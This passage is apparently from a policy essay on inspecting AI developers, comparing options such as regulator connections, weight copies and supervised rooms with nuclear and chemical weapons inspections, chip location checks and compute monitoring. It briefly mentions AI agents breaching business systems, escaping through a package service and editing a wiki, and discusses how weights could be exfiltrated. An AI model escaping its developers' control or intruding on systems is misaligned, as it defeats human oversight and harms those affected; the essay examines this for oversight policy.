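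Anthropic said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, according to Abdullahi (2026), *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. This limits what the episode proves. The attackers got in through a supplier but reached only ordinary business systems, which suggests that Anthropic had separated those systems from its most valuable secrets. A regulator's connection would be more dangerous than the software that Cathedral exploited, because its purpose would be to give access across that separation.

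A connection might also give a model a way out, as the package service Artifactory did for OpenAI's agents.

The argument is much weaker against supervised visits to a few companies. Only a few developers would have to prepare for inspectors, rather than the hundreds of thousands that Abelson and colleagues considered, and none would have to add a secret function to a product. Inspectors can usually wait a day for two people to unlock a system, so the keys could be kept offline or divided between people. A visit would not need to expose the public's conversations either. An inspector investigating an escaped agent needs the logs of internal tests, and could examine customers' chats only under a separate order.

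Even if inspectors only visit, a developer that opens its laboratory to one country's inspectors will find it harder to refuse the next country where it sells its models. It can still refuse and leave that market, but it would have much less control over a copy of its weights that it had already handed over.

### A connection, a copy or a room

The European Union's power to demand access to weights could in principle lead to any of three arrangements, which differ in what an outside hacker or a dishonest official could steal.

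| Arrangement | What a hacker could steal | What a dishonest official could steal | What the developer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent connection | Anything the connection reaches, from anywhere in the world | The same, using a genuine login | Unusual traffic, if it may keep logs |
| Copy held by the regulator | The whole model, without attacking the developer | The whole model | Probably nothing |
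| Supervised room at the developer | Little more than before the visit, if the room has no outside connection | What the official can remember or smuggle out | Most of what visitors do |

A copy of the model is the worst of these options for security because it doubles the number of places where a thief can find the model, and the developer cannot revoke it. A regulator that collected copies from every frontier developer would become the kind of concentrated target that Abelson and colleagues describe. The regulator would also have to buy and run powerful computers to use the copies.

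Limiting a connection's speed can make it safer. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief could copy them in a little over two hours at a billion bits per second, but would need about 93 days at a million bits per second, which would give the developer much more time to notice. The slower connection would still be fast enough for sending prompts and reading the model's answers. It would be less suitable for examining the model's internal activity, which can produce enormous amounts of data, unless the analysis ran on the developer's own computers. Any minimum speed the Commission sets should therefore be too low to help a thief.

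Limiting the connection's speed protects weights better than it protects short secrets. A description of a training method or a flaw in a safeguard could pass through even a very slow connection in seconds. A visitor to a supervised room can also remember such secrets, but the room limits the risk to a few people whose names the developer knows.

The main drawback of a supervised room is that the developer controls the computers inspectors use and can watch the inspectors work, though a sealed log would keep their searches private. For most investigations, the room offers the best balance, with a slow, temporary connection for tests that do not require anyone to be present. A regulator that wants its own copy of the weights should have to show why neither is enough.

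### Backdoors in AI chips

Governments could also build access into the chips that developers use to train and run their models. This proposal is closer to Clipper, because the manufacturer would put the same mechanism into equipment for customers worldwide.

In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over suspicions that a chip it sold in China contained a backdoor. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He denied that Nvidia's chips had any of these and argued that they never should, because a hidden control would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip as proof that the idea had already failed. He did not object to tools that the owner chooses to use, such as those that find or erase a lost phone.

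Reber's intended readers included American legislators. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, aims to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. As introduced, it would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to report chips that had been diverted. It would also have officials study further security mechanisms. The bill does not call for a remote off switch, but critics could reasonably see the study as a step toward one.

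Supporters of location checks reply that finding a chip is very different from controlling it. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a method based on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its own secret key and returns. If the exchange takes time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, the chip can be no further away than *ct*/2. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply that reaches a server in Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds cannot have come from a chip in Shanghai. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner.

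The reply is sound with respect to theft. Someone who stole a chip's signing key could make a smuggled chip appear to be where it should be, while someone who stole the key to an off switch could shut down a hospital's computers or a rival's data centre. Nvidia seems to accept the distinction in practice, since Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional location software for customers to install. Reber's objection has more force against a compulsory check that the manufacturer could later expand through a software update. A legislature could answer it by requiring a mechanism that can only sign and return a number, and by publishing the design for outsiders to test, as Abelson and colleagues asked of the police.

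Such a check would help an authority find computers that a developer had not declared. It would not show what those computers were running, so an official who suspected that a model had escaped would still need the developer's logs.

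## How well have nuclear and chemical weapons inspections on suspicion worked?

Two arms control treaties let international inspectors look beyond what a government has declared. Nuclear inspectors have formally invoked this power in two countries, Romania and North Korea. No state has ever requested the equivalent inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

### Ordinary nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. A model agreement, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), sets the terms. Each government declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors compare the accounts with plant records and their own measurements. For each area of a plant they calculate:

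material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store started the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, received 20 kg, shipped 30 kg and now holds 89 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for, either because of a measurement error or because someone took it. Routine inspectors can visit only agreed "strategic points", and usually give a day's or a week's notice. In 2024 they made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

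Accounting can reveal that declared material is missing but is much less useful for finding material that a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while routine inspections continued. Leslie Thorne, an IAEA inspector, said the system "was never designed to uncover the Iraqi situation" (Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*).

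### The legal basis of a special inspection

Paragraph 73 of the model agreement already gave the agency a stronger power, the special inspection. The agency can carry one out if it considers the information it has, including the government's explanations, inadequate for its work. It does not have to show that anyone has broken the rules, and it can ask to see places that are closed to routine inspectors.

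Under paragraph 77, however, the agency must first consult the government, and it gets access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the dispute can go to the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors or to arbitration. Paragraph 18 lets the Board bypass that process by deciding that access is "essential and urgent" and calling on the government to grant it without delay. If the agency still cannot verify that no material has gone into weapons, paragraph 19 lets the Board report the matter to the UN Security Council.

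Inspectors cannot force their way in. But invoking the power to inspect on suspicion turns a request that a government could decline into a legal demand, and refusing that demand can put the government in breach.

In February 1992, with Iraq in mind, the IAEA's Board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections and to have access to additional locations. It also said it expected special inspections only on "rare occasions" (IAEA, *Strengthening of the Safeguards System*, 1992). The British government told Parliament that the right extended to places that states had not declared (Hansard, 1992).

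Some lawyers and governments dispute the IAEA's claim to authority over undeclared sites. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), a reply to a former IAEA lawyer, calls that claim a revision that began after the Gulf War. Brazil argued in the IAEA Board that a safeguards agreement could not evolve and that any new duty needed a new legal instrument (Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013)). The text of the agreement favours the agency, since paragraph 73 expressly covers locations beyond those open to ordinary inspection and the agreement applies to all peaceful nuclear material, declared or not. But a reluctant government can still use the dispute to argue for delay.

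### North Korea refuses

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month, the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how inspectors came to doubt this.

Reprocessing separates the plutonium in used reactor fuel from radioactive waste. The isotopes in both depend on the fuel's history in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one batch should match. Inspectors sampled both and by July 1992 had found that the samples did not match. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch meant there should have been more plutonium and more waste somewhere.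 The analysis suggested several reprocessing operations but could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The agency estimates that about 8 kg is enough for a bomb.

Missing nuclear waste was a better thing to look for in North Korea than missing plutonium, because it is far bulkier. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite pictures pointed to two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. IAEA officials had visited one in September 1992 and were told it was a one-storey building holding military equipment. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. The other site was laid out like a nuclear waste store near Baghdad, and someone had covered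 the ground with earth and planted trees.

Blix first asked for an informal visit, hoping that North Korea would find it less dramatic than a special inspection. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. It also objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that calling a site military did not exempt it from inspection. It also offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate military secrets.

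The Board saw the pictures in a closed session, and on 25 February it declared access essential and urgent without a vote. North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the "state of semi-war" that its supreme commander had ordered. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

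The UN Security Council (1993) encouraged more consultations and adopted a resolution on 11 May, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that could have revealed the fuel's history. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the agency's Board then cut off all technical aid except medical aid, and North Korea left the agency.

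That October the United States promised to arrange two modern reactors for North Korea in return for a freeze on its programme. North Korea did not have to comply fully until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, as Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspectorate, explains in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The deal collapsed before that point, after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009.

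The inspectors used their own evidence to catch a false declaration within about three months of starting work. Their legal power then did not get them into either site. Using it did make the dispute public, and the freeze that followed kept the plutonium reactor shut for eight years. But North Korea got that deal after refusing an inspection, and other governments could see that refusal had led to an offer.

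### Romania invites inspectors, and Syria keeps them out

The other special inspection, in Romania, was easy because the new government requested it and had no reason to protect the people who had broken the rules. It made the request on 29 April 1992 after discovering undeclared experiments by the former communist regime. Inspectors confirmed that scientists had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985. The Board thanked Romania and reported the case to the Security Council for information only, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992).

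The agency had strong grounds to demand an inspection in Syria but never did. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a building at Dair Alzour. Within days Syria had demolished the remains, bulldozed the site and put up a new building (Clawson and Schenker, *Syria's Reactor*, 2008). Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium of a type Syria had not declared. Syria refused their request to see three other sites.

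*The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt, 2009) called Syria a textbook case for such an inspection and warned that the agency would let its authority weaken through disuse. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, had said that countries, like people, were innocent until proven guilty. The paper argued that a criminal suspect cannot stop the police investigation, whereas a state can prevent proof by refusing access. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, called a special inspection "one of the options" but kept asking Syria to cooperate voluntarily (The National's *IAEA considers forced inspection of Syrian nuclear site*).

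In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance after the agency concluded, without a special inspection, that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. But the agency could not find out where the uranium had come from or what the other sites were for, and Heinonen reported no further progress by 2019. In June 2025, six months after the Assad government fell, Syria's new rulers agreed to let inspectors visit the suspected sites, much as Romania had cooperated after its own change of government.

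### Why the agency so rarely demands one

Some suspected states gave inspectors access and information without a formal demand. In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (Belfer Center, 2010), Heinonen wrote that the IAEA could have invoked its special inspection power in South Korea and Libya, but that both countries opened their sites and answered questions. The possibility of a formal demand may have encouraged them to cooperate. However, Libya had already decided to give up its weapons programme, and its agreement with Britain and the United States probably mattered more.

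Heinonen also blamed a misreading of the Board's phrase "rare occasions". The Board meant that few governments would give cause for a special inspection, but some members came to treat the power as purely theoretical. North Korea's reaction made them more cautious, because a director general who demands access must be ready for the state to leave the treaty.

Some governments also favored restraint because they thought the agency's job was to check declarations, and they feared "fishing expeditions" and the use of foreign intelligence, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1997). They had reason to be wary of intelligence, because a hostile government can choose which pictures to share. But the agency has no spies of its own, and under a rule against outside information, it would have had mismatched samples and no idea where to look for the waste.

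The longer the agency went without a special inspection, the more a demand for one looked like an accusation. Herman Nackaerts, who succeeded Heinonen as head of the inspectorate, said that "the threshold has become very high" and that the agency hoped to make such inspections more routine (Mail & Guardian).

### What the Additional Protocol added

The agency already had a more routine tool, the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. Governments that add it to their safeguards agreements must declare far more, from uranium mines to waste, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. They must also describe their plans for the next ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Wider declarations give inspectors more to check. If a laboratory publishes a paper on enrichment work that its government never declared, for instance, the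 agency can ask why.

Even preparing a declaration can lead a state to disclose secret work. In August 2004, when South Korea submitted its first declaration under the protocol, it told the agency that its scientists had enriched milligrams of uranium in 2000 without reporting it.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", which lets them visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. They can ask to visit any location, although at an undeclared one their main right is to take environmental samples, such as swabs of dust. If the government cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighbouring location or by other means.

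A government can ask for managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question while the inspected party shields unrelated secrets. It can do this to protect commercial information, keep the site safe or avoid spreading knowledge of how to make weapons. An operator might cover a control panel but let inspectors swab the floor beneath it. The restrictions must still let inspectors give credible assurance that the site holds no undeclared material. Similarly, an AI inspector could read an escaped agent's logs on a developer's screen while the developer kept its training methods out of view.

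Complementary access is much more common than special inspections. Inspectors used it 140 times between July 2021 and June 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Because they also use it in countries that nobody suspects, a request need not imply an accusation.

The protocol's main weakness is that governments can decline to adopt it. At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Heinonen found that none of the eight states whose breaches had reached the Board had a protocol in force at the time. A voluntary scheme for AI developers would have the same problem if the companies with the most to hide stayed out.

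### Iran

A state can withdraw access that it granted voluntarily, as Iran did. The International Atomic Energy Agency began asking Iran about undeclared facilities in 2002, but its Board of Governors did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005 and did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006.

A later dispute over Iran's military site at Parchin showed how delay can weaken an inspection. The agency suspected that Iran had tested explosive triggers for a nuclear weapon there, and by 2013 people in Washington were talking about seeking a special inspection (Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013)). The agency did not demand one. In 2015 Iran agreed to have its own staff take samples under the agency's monitoring, but by then it had extensively rebuilt the site.

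Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021 (ABC17 News). Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force.

IAEA inspectors have had no access to Iran's key nuclear facilities since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several of them during a 12-day war. The agency estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. That stockpile contains roughly ten times the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the agency considers enough for a bomb. A report dated 27 February 2026 noted that the IAEA's Board had demanded information on Iran's nuclear material and centrifuges in November 2025 (IAEA, 2026). A new war began the day after the report's date.

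In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran gave inspectors access, just after an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to admit them (The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement. In October, at a Security Council meeting, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, calling this Iran's legal obligation (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). In November Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

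Iran had argued in September that routine inspections were "materially impracticable" under attack (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from Iranian state media). That argument is stronger than North Korea's 1993 complaint about a military exercise. Inspectors cannot safely measure material in bombed buildings while a war continues, and a government has less reason to admit them if its facilities may be bombed anyway. But the danger does not explain why Iran would keep key sites closed until it had a final political agreement. With that condition, Iran is negotiating over access it is legally required to give.

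### The chemical weapons challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a stronger procedure on paper, called a challenge inspection. A member state can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect any place in another member state at short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of a violation can ask the OPCW's Executive Council for clarification. If it still has doubts 60 days later, it can request a special session of all the members. It can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection.

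The Council can stop a chemical inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead on a fixed timetable. Under the special inspection procedure, by contrast, an agency facing a refusal needs its Board's support to go further.

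| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Council decides to stop the inspection | Within 12 hours of receiving the request |
| Accused state receives notice | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
| Accused state starts recording vehicles leaving the site | Within 12 hours of their arrival |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of their arrival |
| Inspectors get inside | Within 108 hours of their arrival |
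| Inspection ends | Within 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it |

A state given the minimum notice could therefore keep inspectors outside for up to five days. Once they are inside, it can use managed access: covering equipment, removing sensitive papers, logging off computers or limiting inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. If it limits what they see, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

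The Convention also lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches. When the US Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required officials to get a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection if the owner of the premises refuses consent. American courts require less for an ordinary regulatory inspection, where a neutral inspection plan is enough. Congress then let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The Convention contains no such exception, and another government that wanted to refuse an inspection could cite the American example.

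### Why no state has issued a challenge

The United States has accused Iran of breaking the Convention, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Both accusations were serious enough to justify a challenge inspection, and either accuser could have requested one, but neither did.

A state that requests a challenge inspection risks a great deal. It may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and five days may be long enough for the accused state to remove a small stock of chemicals. If inspectors then find nothing, the accused state can claim it has been cleared. It can also request an inspection of its accuser.

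The OPCW has quieter ways to deal with most problems. UNIDIR (2023) describes informal clarifications, technical assistance and Executive Council decisions that set targets for a state to meet, and considers that these have resolved a range of lapses. They work best when a government has fallen behind or made a mistake, and are much less useful when it is deliberately hiding weapons.

On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. If the allies had requested one at once, the convention's timetable would have allowed inspectors to enter a site before the strikes. An inspection might have shown whether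 the suspect site held chemical weapons. But the allies also wanted to punish Syria and deter further attacks, which an inspection alone could not have done.

The Arms Control Association (2021), a Washington advocacy group, wants member states to use the procedure in order to set a precedent. A test at a site that nobody suspects would show whether the timetable is workable, but it would be little evidence of how an accused government would behave.

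### What AI regulators could test

No challenge inspection has ever taken place, which could mean that the threat of one deters cheating or that nobody believes the threat. Cases where there were good grounds for an inspection can help show which explanation is right. In Syria, the nuclear agency had physical evidence and the government refused access, yet the agency never invoked its strongest power, which suggests that the threat had lost credibility. The same test can apply to the European Commission. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's answers about the summer's incidents prove inadequate and the Commission never evaluates a model, developers will have reason to think it never will.

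Regular inspections might prevent this. A law could require a few in-depth inspections of AI developers every year, chosen partly by lot, so that being inspected would not imply an accusation. Regulators would also learn how to carry out such inspections before an emergency.

Suspicions are harder to support with evidence in AI than in nuclear work. Producing plutonium leaves waste and stealing it leaves a shortage, but copying a model leaves the original intact. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its computers are doing. The closest equivalents to the North Korean samples are traces outside the developer's control, such as Hugging Face's record of the intrusion and the agents' edits to the German wiki. A law would need to let inspectors act on such traces and on tips from governments and competitors. It could reduce the risk of malicious tips by requiring some independent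 support for them, such as Blix had from the agency's own samples in addition to the satellite pictures.

A domestic regulator can go to court when a company refuses access, whereas the IAEA could only report North Korea to governments that disagreed about what to do. Penalties still have to come quickly, because a developer can finish a training run or delete a model while lawyers argue. Acton and his co-authors proposed treating Syria's refusal as a breach in itself, but sparing Syria sanctions if it then cooperated fully, even if the building turned out to have been a reactor. An AI law could similarly impose a daily fine for refusing access, without requiring proof of the suspected danger, and reduce the penalty for any violation inspectors found if the developer let them in promptly.

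## Could outsiders inspect a government's AI program or a rival country's labs?

A regulator can take a company to court, but has much less power over an army or an intelligence agency. Governments may build frontier AI themselves, or pay contractors to do it in secret. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one large project in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would carry out the biggest training runs together at heavily guarded sites. Security strict enough to keep spies out of such a site would also keep out most regulators and independent evaluators.

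### Who can look into secret work at home

In the United States, inspectors general have some of the closest access because they audit and investigate government departments from the inside. The Defense Department's inspector general examined military AI and reported in 2020 that several offices and contractors had not consistently protected their AI data. But the secretary of defense can stop an inquiry that touches on intelligence or sensitive operations, and then only has to explain the decision to Congress.

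Congressional committees can demand classified briefings and refuse to fund a program. But for the most secret military programs, the law lets the Defense Department inform only the committees' senior members, who may have no technical staff cleared to help them. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, noted in 2022 that the Pentagon's first inventory of AI projects left out classified ones.

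Courts are an even weaker check. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused, citing national security, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The Air Force declassified the report decades later. It described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

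In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, supervises how intelligence agencies and the police use their surveillance powers. The commissioner's inspectors can demand documents and access to an agency's systems. If an agency trained a model on personal data it had collected in bulk, the inspectors could examine how it handled the data, but they have no general mandate to ask whether the model is safe. They have also missed serious problems within their mandate. In February 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that it had been storing surveillance data without proper controls. A tribunal later found that the failings went back to late 2014.

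### Two tests of independence

Starting in 2009, staff of the Senate intelligence committee read more than six million pages of CIA records about the agency's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA made them work in a building it had leased, on computers it supplied, but agreed to stay out of their part of the network. When the staff obtained an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms, CIA employees searched the committee's files to find out how they got it.

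Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, disclosed the search in March 2014. John Brennan, the CIA's director, denied any hacking. A CIA lawyer had already asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly entered the committee's files, and that the accusation against the staff was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. Nobody was prosecuted, and a review board he had set up recommended no discipline.

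Oversight survived, since the inspector general contradicted the director and the committee published a summary of its report that December. But the episode shows that a host who controls the computers in a supervised room may use them to watch the inspectors. Inspectors of a government AI program would need their own machines, or a record of every login that the host could not alter.

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Defense Department's. The law required 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight, because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

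An inspector general can therefore embarrass an agency's director, as the CIA's did, but keeps the job only as long as the president allows it. Britain's commissioner has more protection. The prime minister can remove the commissioner mid-term only if both houses of Parliament agree, except in cases such as a criminal conviction. A law on government AI could copy that rule, but in the United States it would probably face a constitutional challenge because the Supreme Court has been widening the president's power to dismiss officials.

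### Exemptions for armies and nuclear powers

The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. The exclusion covers a system built only for an intelligence agency, but a company that sells a model to both an army and the public still has to follow the rules for the public product.

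The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar exemption, since it requires inspections only of members without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have each volunteered some civilian sites for the IAEA to choose from, but not military ones. An AI treaty on the same pattern would exempt the United States and China, the leading AI powers, whose programs other countries would most want to inspect.

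### What an inspector could count

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

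Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined 20 hardware methods of monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on AI computing. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, and speculative. The five monitoring methods received these ratings:

| Method | What it could show | Rating | Main weakness |
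|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and hardware records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Currently deployable | They miss privately owned data centres |
| Software that classifies a computer's activity | Whether it is training AI | Currently deployable with a cooperative cloud company, near-term against evasion | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
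| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large order | Near-term | A customer can split the order among several companies |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Climate simulations and other heavy computing look similar |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Requires research and development | No working prototype exists |

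A training run's size affects how easily outsiders can detect it. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. Belfield's 5-gigawatt run would use about 33,000 times as much. Infrared cameras could detect the heat from a site that large, whereas BLOOM's computers could have fitted in an ordinary industrial building.

Chip meters would give an inspector a far more precise figure. In one design, each chip contains 10,000 small security blocks that use up an authorised allowance as the chip works. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. Chips already count their operations, but those counters are designed to find faults, and an owner could interfere with them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months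 to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so a treaty could not rely on them for at least five and a half years.

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. These include the meters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and limits enforced by the chip itself. A government could in principle take a chip apart and defeat almost any protection, so Ansari recommends aiming for devices that reveal tampering. IAEA seals work this way, since a broken seal shows inspectors where to look even though it doesn't stop a theft.

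### What leaves little trace

Better algorithms can replace some of the chips, and developing them takes much less equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total, which is a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Scher considers clusters this small effectively undetectable.

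A secret program could test ideas in small experiments, but many innovations stop working at larger scale, and others show their full value only there, so the program would eventually need more chips and become easier to find. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for an authority to interview the most important ones. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and inspectors would have a much harder time finding a copied model than a missing scientist.

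Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI more capable than people. The paper lists 28 possible ways for governments to verify a ban on certain research. Authorities could search for hidden projects through intelligence gathering, interviews or sting operations. They could put auditors inside known developers, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978, or have an AI system read a developer's code and report only suspected violations. They could also check what declared chips were running, or stop powerful models and algorithms from spreading.

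The list offers options that have not been tested as a system. Scher acknowledges that some are not ready and that others might prove undesirable. The list includes lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that they work as a screening tool. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Even if the figure is right, it applies to researchers who fear the law, and a government running a secret program can promise not to prosecute its own scientists.

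### Proposals for an agency and a treaty

Belfield's plan would start with national regulation. Countries would agree on common safeguards, and an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would monitor whether national regulators applied them, eventually through trial inspections of data centres. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips. Officials would give each chip an identity number, record who owned it and check samples at random.

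An auditor could check for undeclared training runs, without revealing what a chip was doing, by sending a calculation to randomly chosen chips and timing the replies. A late reply would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor could then ask for an explanation.

Access to chips is a strong incentive for countries that cannot make them, but a weaker one for China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China may buy. Bessent said China was trying to build its own chips but was probably many years behind. If it catches up, withholding foreign chips will no longer persuade it to accept inspectors. Ansari likewise warns that the few dominant manufacturers may lose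 their dominance before the new hardware is ready.

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would go much further. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It would also prohibit research that advances frontier AI and allow challenge inspections of suspected sites. The draft centres on the United States and China, so it avoids the nuclear treaty's exemption for the strongest powers. An eight-chip experiment would fall below the monitoring threshold, so the agreement would need to verify research as well as chips.

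Scher suggests that inspectors search suspected sites under international warrants, perhaps approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. This would reassure a government that foreign inspectors could not search its offices at will, but a government that expected a search could hold out for a lenient judge or delay the appointment. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because the accused state cannot refuse it.

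### When an inspection reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified a more basic obstacle in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is keeping its promise, but if they see too much, their governments may learn how to attack the state or overtake it. A deal is possible only if every party can safely allow enough openness to convince its rivals. Otherwise, two governments may both prefer a deal to an arms race and still be unable to make one.

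Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. It had reason to think they might expose its leaders to attack. In January 1999, a few weeks after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

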